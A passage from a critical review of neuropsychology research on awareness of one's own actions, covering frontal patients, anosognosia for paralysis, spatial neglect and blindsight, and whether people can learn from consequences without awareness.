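Healthy people do have such vague impressions. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people to steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. The computer deflected the cursor on most trials, by about 20 degrees on average. After each movement, people said whether there had been a deflection and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They missed about a third of the deflections but still brought the cursor to the target.

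Their confidence averaged 3.7 when they wrongly reported no deflection and 4.6 when they correctly reported none. Their confidence in these "no" answers also fell as the cursor strayed further from a straight path. So they had some sense of how well the movement had gone, even when they reported no deflection.

They were also cautious about saying "yes". According to signal detection theory, someone with their sensitivity (d′ = 1.6) and no bias towards either answer would report about 79 per cent of the deflections. They reported 67 per cent, so some of the misses probably reflect reluctance to say "yes" rather than a lack of information.

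Pereira and colleagues conclude that people monitor their movements better than Fourneret and Jeannerod thought. But the two experiments tested different things. People may be able to sense how large an error was without knowing where their hand went, in which case both results would be correct.

The frontal patients gave no confidence ratings, so nobody knows whether they lacked even this vague sense of error. Another experiment makes it less likely that they were merely reluctant to speak. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* reports that patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex did a perceptual task as well as healthy people and were just as confident on average, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. The same patients rated their memories normally, so they understood the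 scale and were willing to use it. The perceptual task tested their judgments of what they saw rather than how they moved, but the result shows that frontal damage can impair people's insight into their performance without impairing the performance.

Pereira and colleagues also found that activity in this part of the brain increased with the cursor's error but did not follow confidence. They think the region monitors how well an action is going, which fits the results from the tracing patients. Other frontal areas also contribute to awareness of movement. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* reports that stimulating either the premotor or the sensory cortex interrupted patients' hand movements, but only premotor stimulation greatly altered their awareness of the movement. Some paralysed patients even believe they have moved when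 they have not.

### Control without felt effort

Another frontal patient kept a different kind of control but lost a feeling that normally accompanies it. In *Effortless control*, Naccache, Dehaene and colleagues (2005) studied RMB, a 50-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged the inner surface of her left frontal lobe, including the anterior cingulate cortex. They expected her to have trouble with the Stroop test, in which she had to press one button for green ink and another for red while ignoring the printed word, French for "red" or "green".

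She took an average of 707 milliseconds to respond when the word matched the ink and 827 when it didn't. She was slow overall, but the 120-millisecond difference was within the normal range. She adjusted to difficulty as healthy people do. A mismatch slowed her by 176 milliseconds after a matching word, but by only 53 after another mismatch. Psychologists often take this pattern to mean that one difficult trial makes people concentrate harder on the next, although Naccache and colleagues note that memory for the previous trial could also produce it.

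After each of 96 pairs of trials, RMB had to say which of the two had felt more difficult. Ten healthy people picked their slower trial between 67 and 85 per cent of the time. RMB did so 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. She was still at chance when she answered by choosing a smiling or a sad face.

She still kept track of what she was doing. She could say whether the first trial of a pair had been a match (82 per cent correct) and which of two responses had taken longer (75 per cent), and she noticed her errors. She once explained that a trial had been tricky and should have felt harder, but that she felt no difficulty. Healthy people's skin conductance rose more after mismatches, while hers stayed flat. Her skin conductance rose normally when she looked at emotional pictures, and she reported feelings about them.

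Naccache and colleagues infer that the feeling of effort is a by-product of control, not its cause. RMB's results are good evidence that a person can adjust to difficulty without feeling it, at least in a simple task. They don't show that a person can adjust without knowing about the difficulty, because RMB knew which trials were hard. She also had trouble with more complicated tasks. The right side of her anterior cingulate cortex was intact, and scalp recordings suggested that it still responded to mismatches.

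RMB also played the Iowa gambling task. She chose equally from the good and bad decks throughout, and her skin conductance before choosing did not differ between them. After two large losses she remarked that she knew she shouldn't use that deck. At the end she correctly named both bad decks, and when asked why she had kept choosing them, she smiled and said "you never know". Naccache and colleagues conclude that only some kinds of control depend on bodily signals. But her choices could equally reflect a failure to abandon decks that had paid well at first. Fellows and Farah's rearranged version of the game supports that explanation for similar patients.

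### Are frontal patients less conscious?

RMB and the tracing patients were unaware of something specific. Some theories hold that the prefrontal cortex is necessary for conscious experience in general. If so, frontal damage might impair consciousness much more broadly.

People can remain plainly conscious after extensive frontal damage. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, describe Patient A, who toured a neurological institute after surgeons had removed most of both his frontal lobes. His party included two distinguished neurologists, but nobody noticed anything unusual for more than an hour. Another patient's IQ improved after surgeons removed nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Some people with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes stop speaking and moving, but those who recover typically say they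 were conscious and lacked the motivation to respond. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, report that even self-awareness can survive damage to much of this area.

Careful testing does reveal a smaller effect. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, showed patients with prefrontal damage brief stimuli followed by a mask. The patients needed easier viewing conditions than healthy people to see the stimuli, especially if the damage was at the front of the left hemisphere. Their reports of seeing the stimuli were more impaired than their accuracy. When the researchers accounted for whether patients said they had seen a stimulus, the patients' accuracy was essentially normal.

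Del Cul and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex contributes to conscious perception. Boly and colleagues reply that the patients still experienced the stimuli, so the prefrontal cortex may only influence activity elsewhere that produces the experience. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* reports that eight patients with damage to the lower frontal cortex saw fewer spontaneous changes in an ambiguous image than 13 patients whose strokes had spared it. This result fits either view. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews recordings from inside the skull, which broadly favour the sensory areas as the source of conscious perception.

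In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel defends the prefrontal theories and objects to how critics use patients like A as evidence against them. According to these theories, the mechanisms that make an experience conscious are also needed to report it. A patient who reports seeing red therefore still has enough of those mechanisms, regardless of what the scan shows. People with the most complete damage are also unlikely to survive in a state that allows testing. And patients may fail to notice that their experience has changed, as people who lose half their visual field after a stroke often do.

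The first objection is correct, but it makes the theories very hard to test with patients, because any report of an experience counts as a sign that the relevant tissue has survived. Michel's answer is to use controlled tasks instead of casual reports. In the best of these, including the masking experiment, patients had a higher threshold for experience but did not lose it.

A raised threshold might also explain the tracing results. If frontal patients need a stronger signal to report a faint picture, they may also need a larger tilt to report that the line is wrong. Nobody has tested the same patients on both tasks. Whatever the explanation, the tracing patients were awake, followed instructions and watched the line that guided their corrections, but they were unaware that it didn't match the movement of their hand.

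## Anosognosia for paralysis: denied deficits that still shape behaviour

After a stroke, some people who cannot move one side of the body insist that they can. Neurologists call the paralysis hemiplegia and the unawareness of it anosognosia, a term Joseph Babinski coined in 1914. People with anosognosia may not notice that their hand hasn't moved at all, whereas the frontal patients in the tracing experiment did not notice that their hand was moving in a different direction from the line they saw.

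Some patients who deny their paralysis behave as if they knew about it. They say they will lift a tray with both hands, then take hold of it near the middle with their unaffected hand. If earlier failures taught them to do this, they are acting on consequences that they deny. Others keep attempting things they can't do, which suggests that learning from a failure may require awareness of it.

### Diagnosis and course

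Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe the four-point scale that many researchers use. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked about their general health, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 if they deny it even then. In a common demonstration, the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand, then asks whether they did it, and some patients say they did.

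Estimates of how often anosognosia for paralysis occurs range from 15 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates for damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body, of 32 per cent very soon after the stroke, 18 per cent within the first week and 5 per cent at six months. Most patients therefore regain awareness fairly quickly, and experiments done a month or more after the stroke involve an unusual minority. Interviews may miss anosognosia in people with damage to the left side of the brain, who often have trouble with language. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead, 40 per cent of 33 such patients showed signs of it.

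The condition also fluctuates. A patient can answer correctly and deny the paralysis moments later, or admit to a weak leg but deny a weak arm. Patients in rehabilitation hear the same questions so often that they may learn the expected answers. *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who said he couldn't move his left arm but was sure he could light a fire.

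Many patients also have sensory loss, some mental impairment or spatial neglect (a failure to notice one side of space). These problems may contribute, but none is enough to explain anosognosia. Some people with severe neglect know that they are paralysed, and some who deny their paralysis have no neglect.

### Why a still arm can seem to move

The leading motor account relies on the comparison between predicted and actual feedback that researchers also use to explain unnoticed corrections. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010) apply it to paralysis in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. On this account, when a patient intends to raise a paralysed arm, the brain's prediction is enough to make the arm feel as if it is moving. The missing feedback should contradict the prediction, but the damaged brain doesn't register this, so the patient believes the arm went up. Chris Frith and colleagues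 suggested that the feedback is missing or neglected, whereas Anna Berti and colleagues think the damage affects the comparison itself.

Kenneth Heilman proposed nearly the opposite, that the patient never forms an intention to move, so the brain predicts no movement and the motionless arm doesn't contradict any prediction. That would explain why patients don't discover their paralysis, but it less easily explains why they would feel that they had moved.

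Muscle recordings have given mixed results. One patient did not tense his chest muscles when asked to squeeze with his weak hand, which is what Heilman would expect, but he was only partly paralysed and could still squeeze a little. Another patient, who was fully paralysed, tensed a muscle at the back of the neck on the affected side when she tried to reach, as a healthy person did. These are single cases, and they don't show whether the intention to move produces the false belief.

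Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested that with a lifelike rubber hand. They hid the paralysed left hand of four patients with anosognosia and four without, and put the rubber hand where the patients would take it for their own. On each trial, the patients were told to move their left hand themselves, expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. The rubber hand either moved or stayed still, and the patients said whether their left hand had moved.

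The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved if they had intended to move it. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it was still. The patients without anosognosia did not make these false claims. The effect of intention counts against neglect as the explanation, because the hand was in the same place each time, and against a general inability to notice contradicted expectations.

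The reported statistic, U = 16, means that every patient with anosognosia scored higher than every patient without it. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so chance alone would produce this separation in the predicted direction about once in 70 experiments. The result is decent evidence from a very small sample, though weaker than the reported p < 0.001 suggests.

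The experiment fits the motor account, but a strong wish to be able to move could produce the same pattern. Someone with that wish has a reason to report success after trying to move the hand, but much less reason to report movement when the experimenter was supposed to move it.

### Circles from a paralysed hand

The healthy hand provides better evidence that the intention survives. When people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become oval. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, asked whether this would still happen if the circle-drawing hand was paralysed. They tested three patients with anosognosia, five who knew they were paralysed and ten healthy people, all blindfolded. Everyone drew vertical lines with the right hand in 12-second trials. In some trials they drew only the lines, and in others they were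 also asked to draw circles with the left hand or to imagine doing so.

When asked to draw the circles, all three patients with anosognosia drew more oval lines, by about as much as healthy people did. They rated their motionless left hand's performance 3 or 4 out of 4. Patients who were aware of their paralysis still drew straight lines. Imagining the circles had no significant effect in any group, so Beccherle and colleagues' description of the patients as merely imagining the movement is misleading.

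Garbarini and colleagues also tested two patients with motor neglect, who can move the affected hand but tend not to use it. The lines they drew with the other hand stayed straight too, even though the affected hand could have drawn circles. In the patients with anosognosia, the lines were distorted although the affected hand could not move. The obvious difference is that only the patients with anosognosia were trying to draw circles.

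A false belief about the hand doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Elizabeth Franz and Vilayanur Ramachandran found it in amputees who vividly felt a missing arm moving, although they knew it was gone. The patients who were aware of their paralysis may not have tried to draw the circles, since they knew they couldn't. Pressing them to try as hard as possible would help to separate the effect of trying from the effect of belief.

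In this experiment, the patients' plan for the left hand altered what the right hand did, but the left hand's failure to move did not. The oval lines are therefore not an example of action guided by consequences, although the experiment is sometimes grouped with evidence that patients secretly know about their paralysis. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that the aware patients' motor systems had learned not to plan movements for the paralysed hand. If anything, the oval lines suggest that the motor systems of the patients with anosognosia had not learned this, despite a similar period of paralysis (28 to 62 days, compared with 25 to 60 for the aware patients).

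### Lifting a tray with one hand

To find out whether patients adapt to a paralysis they deny, researchers give them tasks that people normally do with two hands but can manage with one. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, asked patients to pick up a saucepan, a basin, a tray with six glasses on it, an umbrella and a long wooden rod, and to hold each one level. The right hand belongs at the object's right end when both hands are lifting, but has to go near the middle when it lifts alone.

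All 12 patients with anosognosia said they would use both hands to lift the object. The experimenter then showed them how to do this, and they tried it. Five patients with neglect who knew they were paralysed did the same task but said they would use only the right hand.

| Patients | Number | Average position of the right hand (0 = right end, 50 = middle) |
|---|---|---|
| Denied paralysis, counted as implicitly aware | 5 | 25 to 40 |
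| Denied paralysis, moved towards the middle mainly for the umbrella or rod | 5 | 9 to 20 |
| Denied paralysis, always gripped the right end | 2 | 0 |
| Knew they were paralysed, had neglect | 5 | 43 to 50 |

Moro and colleagues infer that the first five had implicit awareness, because they took account of their paralysis when they acted, even though they denied it in words. They weren't copying the experimenter, who had used both hands. Neglect is unlikely to explain why the other patients gripped the right end, because the aware patients had neglect and still gripped near the middle.

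But the adaptation was incomplete, and these patients' grips were a compromise between a two-handed and a one-handed grip. One of the five patients averaged 25.2, barely above the cut-off of 25. A hand placed a quarter of the way along the 46-centimetre tray is still 11.5 centimetres from the middle, so the tray would tip.

The source of the adaptation is also unclear. The patients had been paralysed for between three weeks and six months and had presumably dropped things. They may also have practised one-handed lifting in rehabilitation, in which case the grip could be a habit triggered by the sight of a tray and need not involve any knowledge of the paralysis. Each patient lifted each object four times, but Moro and colleagues give only the average position of the hand, which doesn't show whether patients gripped the middle from the start or moved towards it after a bad lift. Only a move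 after a bad lift would be direct evidence of learning from failure during the experiment.

Like the tray evidence, other observations suggest that a paralysis patients deny can still shape their behaviour. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou mention patients who deny being paralysed but stay in bed, and patients who admit it but try to walk. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, some patients deny the paralysis and avoid tasks that require the affected limb. In a study by Gianna Cocchini and colleagues, most patients with anosognosia approached two-handed tasks as if both hands worked, but some used a one-handed method.

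Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, found no sign of such hidden knowledge. They asked patients to make 16 two-handed movements, six of which they could manage with one hand, for example by holding a bottle between the legs to open it, or by laying the paralysed hand on a table and hitting it with the other to clap. Two patients who knew they were paralysed used such methods for all six movements, while two patients with anosognosia used none and turned the bottle cap as though the other hand were holding the bottle.

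This result is compatible with the earlier findings. In the tray experiment, five of the 12 patients showed implicit awareness, so the chance that two patients picked at random from that group would both lack it is 7/12 × 6/11, or about 32 per cent. Moving a hand a few centimetres along a tray is also a small adjustment, while putting a bottle between one's legs means abandoning the usual method, so a patient might be capable of the first but not the second.

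Two patients with motor neglect, whose affected hands could move, also failed to use one-handed methods and overrated their performance. So a false feeling of movement is not the only thing that can lead a person to behave as though both hands were working.

Reaction times provide another kind of evidence. Nardone and colleagues found that patients with anosognosia responded more slowly in an attention task when they saw words related to paralysis, whereas patients without anosognosia responded faster to threatening words. In 2010, Fotopoulou and colleagues used sentences in a task that required patients to hold back an automatic response. According to Moro and colleagues, some sentences were about the patients' deficit, and others were neutral or negative in some other way. Patients with anosognosia were slower with the sentences about the deficit, so negative content in general doesn't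 explain the delay.

Such delays are weaker evidence that patients know about the paralysis at some level than many researchers take them to be. By the time of the experiment, doctors and relatives have been telling these patients for days or weeks that their arm doesn't work, so the subject could slow them down because they are tired of arguing about it. The delay shows that paralysis is a sensitive topic for them, but not that they have registered it as a fact about themselves. A grip near the middle of a tray is more persuasive because it suits someone with only one working arm.

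Even the grip shows only that patients can adjust to a deficit they don't acknowledge. They knew they were lifting a tray and could see whether it tipped. Awareness of the paralysis also fluctuates, so a patient who denied it in the interview might have been briefly aware of it when reaching for the tray.

### Admitting a failure when it happens

Some patients acknowledge the paralysis when they try to act, which researchers call emergent awareness. Moro and colleagues asked the same 12 patients to tie a knot, close a coffee pot, clap, deal cards and cut paper. For each action, a patient scored 3 for admitting a problem before starting, 2 for admitting it during the attempt, 1 for admitting it after failing and 0 for never admitting it.

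Moro and colleagues count three of the 12 patients as having emergent awareness. That number means little, because they set the cut-off at the top quarter of the group's own scores, which would pick out about three patients whatever the scores were. But all 12 admitted a problem with at least one action, so none was completely unaffected by failure. Individual totals ranged from 1 to 14 out of 15.

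Patients who scored high on this test tended to adapt their grip on objects less (r = −0.68). One woman, AG, admitted that she would have trouble with four of the five actions before she had tried them, yet she gripped every tray, basin and saucepan at the far right. One man, TD, adapted his grip but admitted problems only after failing, and then with just three actions. This pattern resembles a double dissociation between what patients can say about their paralysis and what they do about it. The study had only 12 patients and used two different sets of tasks, so the result needs replication. But it makes it less likely that the patients who adapted their grip had simply become aware of the paralysis as they reached for the object.

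D'Imperio and colleagues tried to increase emergent awareness with actions that could injure the patient, such as going downstairs or cutting their nails with scissors. They asked eight patients with anosognosia and eight without to rate their ability in an interview and just before, during and after each attempt. The experimenters stopped every attempt before anyone could get hurt. Patients with anosognosia gave more realistic ratings during and after the attempts than before. Both groups gave lower ratings for dangerous actions than for safe ones.

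Patients may have improved partly because they heard the same question four times and took the repetition as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The improvement may also have been limited to the actions they had just tried. When D'Imperio and colleagues asked about other everyday actions before and after the session, the patients with anosognosia improved slightly, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07).

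### Forgetting it again

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, looked at what happens to this awareness immediately afterwards in 11 patients with anosognosia and 15 who knew they were paralysed. Patients first rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on a pair of gloves. They then had up to a minute to try it, rated how well they had done, and, without a break, rated again how well they could do it. They did this once with the objects on their left, the side that neglect affects, and once with a different task on their right.

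Most patients with anosognosia first rated their ability highly, then admitted after the attempt that they had failed. On the right, most stuck to that judgment when asked about their ability again. On the left, most raised their rating, as if the failure they had just described were little evidence of what they could do. Only three kept the same rating, and one or two of these had not learned anything from the attempt. Patients' initial recognition of the failure did not differ significantly between sides.

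Kirsch and colleagues tried to explain this with a formula in which a patient's neglect reduces the weight of new evidence:

new rating = first rating + (rating of the attempt − first rating) / (1 + n)

Here n is the patient's neglect score, from 0 (none) to 100 (most severe). Suppose a patient first gives a rating of 8, then rates the failed attempt at 0. With no neglect, the new rating is 8 + (0 − 8)/1 = 0, so the patient has fully learned from the failure. With n = 1 the new rating is 4, and with n = 9 it is 7.2, almost as high as before.

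For actions on the left, this formula predicted the patients' ratings better than one that used their stated confidence. But the formula used a single neglect score per patient for both sides, so it can't explain why the same patient would learn from a failure on the right but not from one on the left. Patients also did only one task on each side, and the difference between the sides was only just significant (p = 0.04).

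The basic finding still matters because these patients could say that they had failed to put on the gloves, yet seconds later they rated their ability to do so much as before. Like the frontal patients who recognised their mistakes without becoming more accurate, they show that awareness of an error is not enough for learning from it. In this case, though, a stated belief failed to change. Kirsch and colleagues didn't ask the patients to try again, so nobody knows whether they would have approached the task differently.

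### The damaged connections

Brain scans also suggest that anosognosia involves more than a failure to compare intended with actual movement. Pacella and colleagues compared 95 patients who had anosognosia with 79 who knew they were paralysed, all after right-hemisphere strokes. They mapped the damaged tissue and estimated which long-distance connections the damage would have cut. Anosognosia was linked to damage in three systems: a loop that helps to prepare movements, connections within the limbic system, which supports emotion and memory, and a network that draws attention to significant events. Damage to all three predicted anosognosia better than damage to any one of them.

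The analysis accounted for age, lesion size, neglect, memory and several other group differences. Pacella and colleagues propose that the movement loop registers a failed action, while the other systems help patients appreciate its importance and revise their beliefs about themselves. This would fit patients who admit each failure but still hold the general belief that they can move. However, the scans show only where the damage was, and the functions assigned to each system come largely from other research.

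Moro and colleagues compared brain damage in patients with and without each form of residual awareness. Patients who didn't adapt their grip tended to have damage to deep connections near the front of the brain. Those who didn't admit problems when they tried to act had more damage to the surface of the brain, including the insula. This difference would support a distinction between admitting a problem and adapting to it, but the comparison included 11 patients, and Moro and colleagues want other researchers to confirm it.

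### What repeated failure teaches

Patients with anosognosia fall more often than other stroke patients, sometimes because they try to get out of bed, and some keep trying. The motor account can explain why a patient believes that an arm has just moved, but it less easily explains why the belief persists after a fall, a painful consequence of the paralysis that the patient has no reason to expect.

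If patients who don't notice their failures also don't learn from them, learning may depend on awareness of failure, or the same stroke may have damaged both abilities separately. The patients who adapted their grip suggest that people can make at least some adjustments without acknowledging the paralysis. Such a person might adjust their grip on a tray but still try to walk to the kitchen with it. On this view, acknowledging the deficit would matter most when the person has to apply what a past failure taught them to a new situation. No experiment has tested this directly.

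Patients may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it to themselves. Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could walk, and some overestimated their ability. When asked how well the examiner would walk in the patient's present condition, some of the same patients answered realistically. Answering either question accurately requires knowing about the paralysis.

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a woman with severe anosognosia who suddenly became aware of her paralysis after watching a video of herself. The video showed her answering questions about the paralysis and failing to reach for the examiner's hand with her left hand. While watching, she saw herself from the outside, and she was no longer trying to move, so she had no fresh intention to mistake for a movement. Her awareness lasted, and her mood became markedly worse. When asked later about the period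 of denial, she said that she had kept hoping she could move. A single case can't show which feature of the video made the difference, or rule out that she was about to recover anyway.

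## Neglect and blindsight: choices shaped by things not consciously seen

Many people who deny their paralysis also have spatial neglect and fail to notice things on their left. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess what is there. In both conditions, objects that patients don't consciously see can affect their behaviour. It is harder to establish whether patients can learn from rewards linked to such objects. Some experiments suggest that they can, but the clearest one used monkeys, which can't describe what they see.

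### Attention and sight

Neglect is a failure of attention that usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain. *Gaze-contingent display technology can help to reduce the ipsilesional attention bias* describes its core as a bias of attention towards the side of the damage. A patient might leave the food on the left half of a plate, or overlook the left half of an object wherever it is. The early stages of vision can still work normally. Neppi-Mòdona, Sirovich and colleagues, in *Following the gold trail*, note that patients often miss an ordinary picture on the left when another appears on the right, but are more likely to notice the left picture if it shows a spider or a frightening face. Their brains must have registered something about the picture before they noticed it.

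Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the information from the eyes. Damage on one side causes blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, patients who are made to guess can tell an O from an X in the blind area, and some can grasp objects or walk around obstacles there. *A little history goes a long way* describes a monkey called Helen, who still reached for things after losing visual cortex on both sides. Larry Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey reported her case in 1967.

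A person with neglect can often see an overlooked object once something draws their attention to it. Attention doesn't restore sight in blindsight, because the main route from the eyes to the cortex is damaged. The visual abilities that remain in blindsight probably depend on other routes, especially through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes.

### The burning house

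In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with neglect two drawings of a house that were the same except for flames on the left side of one. She said the drawings were identical, but when asked which house she would prefer to live in, she reliably chose the one without the flames.

Bisiach and Rusconi (1990), in *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect*, followed this up with four patients who couldn't find differences on the left side of paired drawings. The differences sometimes influenced which drawing they preferred, but the patients did not reliably choose the safer item. Tracing the outline usually didn't help them find the difference, even though their fingertip crossed the altered detail or followed its edge.

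Together, the two studies suggest that a detail people can't report can still affect their preferences. They don't show that people understand what the detail means. Someone who understood that a house was on fire would presumably avoid it, whereas someone who registered only that one drawing contained something extra might prefer either drawing.

A much larger study supports this cautious reading. In *Burning houses revisited*, Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025) gave a computerised version of the test to 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. In some pairs one picture had fire on one side, and in others it had only shading. One patient, who did not have neglect, met the preset criteria for reliably preferring the intact pictures while calling the pairs identical. With so many people tested, one such case could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted the criteria, they found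 five more, one of whom had signs of neglect. All six patients disliked the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones, so fear of fire is unlikely to explain their choices.

The two questions in the test also differ in difficulty. A patient with a faint impression that something is different may still answer "the same", because the impression seems too weak to mention. The preference question requires a choice, and a faint impression can be enough to decide it. Manning and Kartsounis suggest that the stories some patients invent about the drawings reflect a degree of "preconscious awareness" of the left side. But such stories could equally come from a vague conscious impression the patient is trying to explain.

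In these studies, choosing a house had no consequences for participants to learn from. If the flames did put the woman off, it was because of what she already knew about fire. Her case is therefore evidence that an unreported detail can influence a decision, but not that people can learn from consequences without awareness.

### Rewards on the neglected side

Lucas Balogh and colleagues (2013), in *Gambling against neglect*, looked for that kind of learning with a visual search game in which targets were worth more on one side than the other. When targets on the left were worth more, both healthy people and patients with neglect gradually searched further to the left, even if they were unaware of the difference. Higher rewards on the right had no such effect in either group.

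The players were looking for targets and were rewarded for finding them, so they lacked only contingency awareness, here knowledge of which side gave higher rewards. *Influence of reward learning on visual attention and eye movements* reports a similar result from healthy people in virtual reality. Higher rewards on the left drew their eyes to the left, and all but two said afterwards that they had not noticed the difference.

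People can use knowledge that such interviews miss. Neppi-Mòdona and colleagues had 15 patients with neglect and a group of healthy people search for gold nuggets under 48 pictures of stones on a touch screen. Each nugget earned a virtual euro, and each scorpion cost 50 cents. After every 20 touches, the computer assigned the lowest rewards to the areas the player had searched most. Players' searches shifted in the same direction as the rewards. Afterwards, no one said that rewards had seemed more common in some areas than others.

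But players also moved further, and changed direction more sharply, after two or more losses in a row than after two or more wins. Someone who knowingly moves on after a couple of scorpions will drift towards the richer side without thinking about sides. The interview would then have the same fault as the one about the stockings, in which shoppers were asked about position but may have been comparing quality.

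The shift itself may also be partly an artefact of the design. Suppose rewards don't influence a player, who searches around the same place every time, with random deviations e₀, e₁ and e₂ in three successive rounds. Between the last two rounds, the search moves by e₂ − e₁. The computer always shifts the rewards away from where the player has just been, so they meanwhile move in proportion to e₀ − e₁. Both quantities contain −e₁, which alone gives them a correlation of 0.5.

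The correlation was 0.42 in the patients and 0.66 in the healthy players. The built-in correlation would be smaller if players tended to stay where they had been in the previous round, so the patients may have followed the rewards to some extent, but a correlation of 0.42 is not good evidence that they did. The patients' searches became less biased to the right by the end, but this change was not significantly larger than in the healthy group (p = 0.10).

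In the best-known reward experiment on neglect, the patients knew the rule. In *Reward modulates spatial neglect*, Malhotra, Soto and colleagues (2012) asked ten patients to circle pound coins on one sheet and brass buttons on another, telling them that they would be paid for each coin they found and nothing for buttons. At the end of the first session, every patient received £15 in vouchers and was falsely told that the amount depended on their performance.

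Patients did about equally well with coins and buttons in the first session, so the promise alone made no measurable difference. In the second session, 1 to 22 days later, they found an average of 11.2 of the 27 coins on the left, up from 6.1, and significantly more coins than buttons on that side. The two patients who did not respond to the reward both had damage in and around the right striatum, which is important for learning from rewards.

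Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the payment made patients more alert or made the coins stand out more. Either way, the reward helped patients notice things they had previously missed. This is good evidence that consequences can influence attention in neglect, but it doesn't show that people learn without awareness, because the patients knew what they would be paid for and consciously saw each coin they circled.

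Lecce, Rotondaro and colleagues (2015), in *Cingulate neglect in humans*, did even more to ensure that patients were aware of the rewards. In each trial, patients pointed to a box on the left and a box on the right, chose one, and then said where the money had appeared. One box paid out on 75 per cent of trials. Patients with neglect generally learned to choose the left box as well as they learned to choose the right one.

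One patient, L.R., learned within 20 trials when the right box gave better rewards, but showed no sign of learning in 120 trials when the left one did. He had no trouble detecting single sights and sounds on his left, so he probably didn't fail to learn because he hadn't noticed the box. His damage included part of the anterior cingulate cortex, but another patient with damage there and no neglect learned normally on both sides. L.R.'s case suggests that noticing what happens on one side is not always enough to learn from it.

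### Signals in a blind field

In most neglect experiments, patients see at least some of the objects that carry the reward. Blindsight allows a stricter test, because the experimenter can put the signal where the patient reports seeing nothing.

Most of the evidence from people concerns fear. In *Affective blindsight*, Hamm, Weike and colleagues (2003) report that a man whose visual cortex no longer worked on either side learned to fear a visual cue, as shown by his startle reflex. According to a summary in NEJM, Silke Anders and colleagues later showed nine patients who were blind in part of their visual field a face that was sometimes followed by a scream. The face then made them startle more strongly at a burst of noise. Dolan and colleagues (2001) studied patient G.Y., who had been conditioned to fear certain faces. When those faces appeared in his blind field, they activated his amygdala,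 a brain region involved in emotion.

This is classical conditioning, in which someone learns that one event predicts another regardless of what they do. The patients could not prevent the scream, so their learning was not action guided by consequences. They were also aware of some of the effects of this learning. According to the abstract that Bownds (2009) quotes in *when seeing outweighs feeling*, faces in the blind field increased the negative emotion patients experienced, so they could feel worse without seeing the cause.

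Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons*, used juice rewards instead of screams. They had removed the primary visual cortex on one side in three monkeys. In the first experiment, two monkeys stared at a point on a screen while a spot appeared above or below it in the affected half of the visual field. One position predicted a large drop of juice, and the other a small drop that came later. After 12 days of training, the monkeys licked more in anticipation of the large drop, about as much as when the spots appeared in the unaffected half. When the researchers swapped the positions, the monkeys gradually switched to licking more for the position that now predicted the large drop.

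Takakuwa and colleagues then used a drug to temporarily silence cells in the superior colliculus on the damaged side. One monkey stopped licking until the juice arrived, and another licked equally for both spots. Without the drug, dopamine cells responded more to the spot that predicted the large drop, and began to distinguish the two spots about 122 milliseconds after they appeared, compared with 112 on the good side. With the colliculus silenced, the cells no longer responded to that spot but did respond to the juice, as they would to an unexpected reward. A signal of the prediction error described earlier would behave this way.

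The colliculus may learn about rewards by itself. *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* reports that in anaesthetised rats, the colliculus developed a new electrical response to a flash of light after 60 pairings with stimulation of the dopamine system. If the rats were fully unconscious, this kind of learning doesn't require awareness. But the change was in one brain structure, not in the animals' behaviour.

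### Training eye movements with an unseen flash

The licking monkeys got juice regardless of what they did. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) made the signal depend on the monkey's behaviour. Two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side searched a blank screen for an invisible target area. When a monkey's gaze rested there for 30 milliseconds, a small rectangle lit up at the edge of the screen. If the gaze stayed for another 200 milliseconds, juice followed two seconds later. The monkeys had already learned that the rectangle signalled juice.

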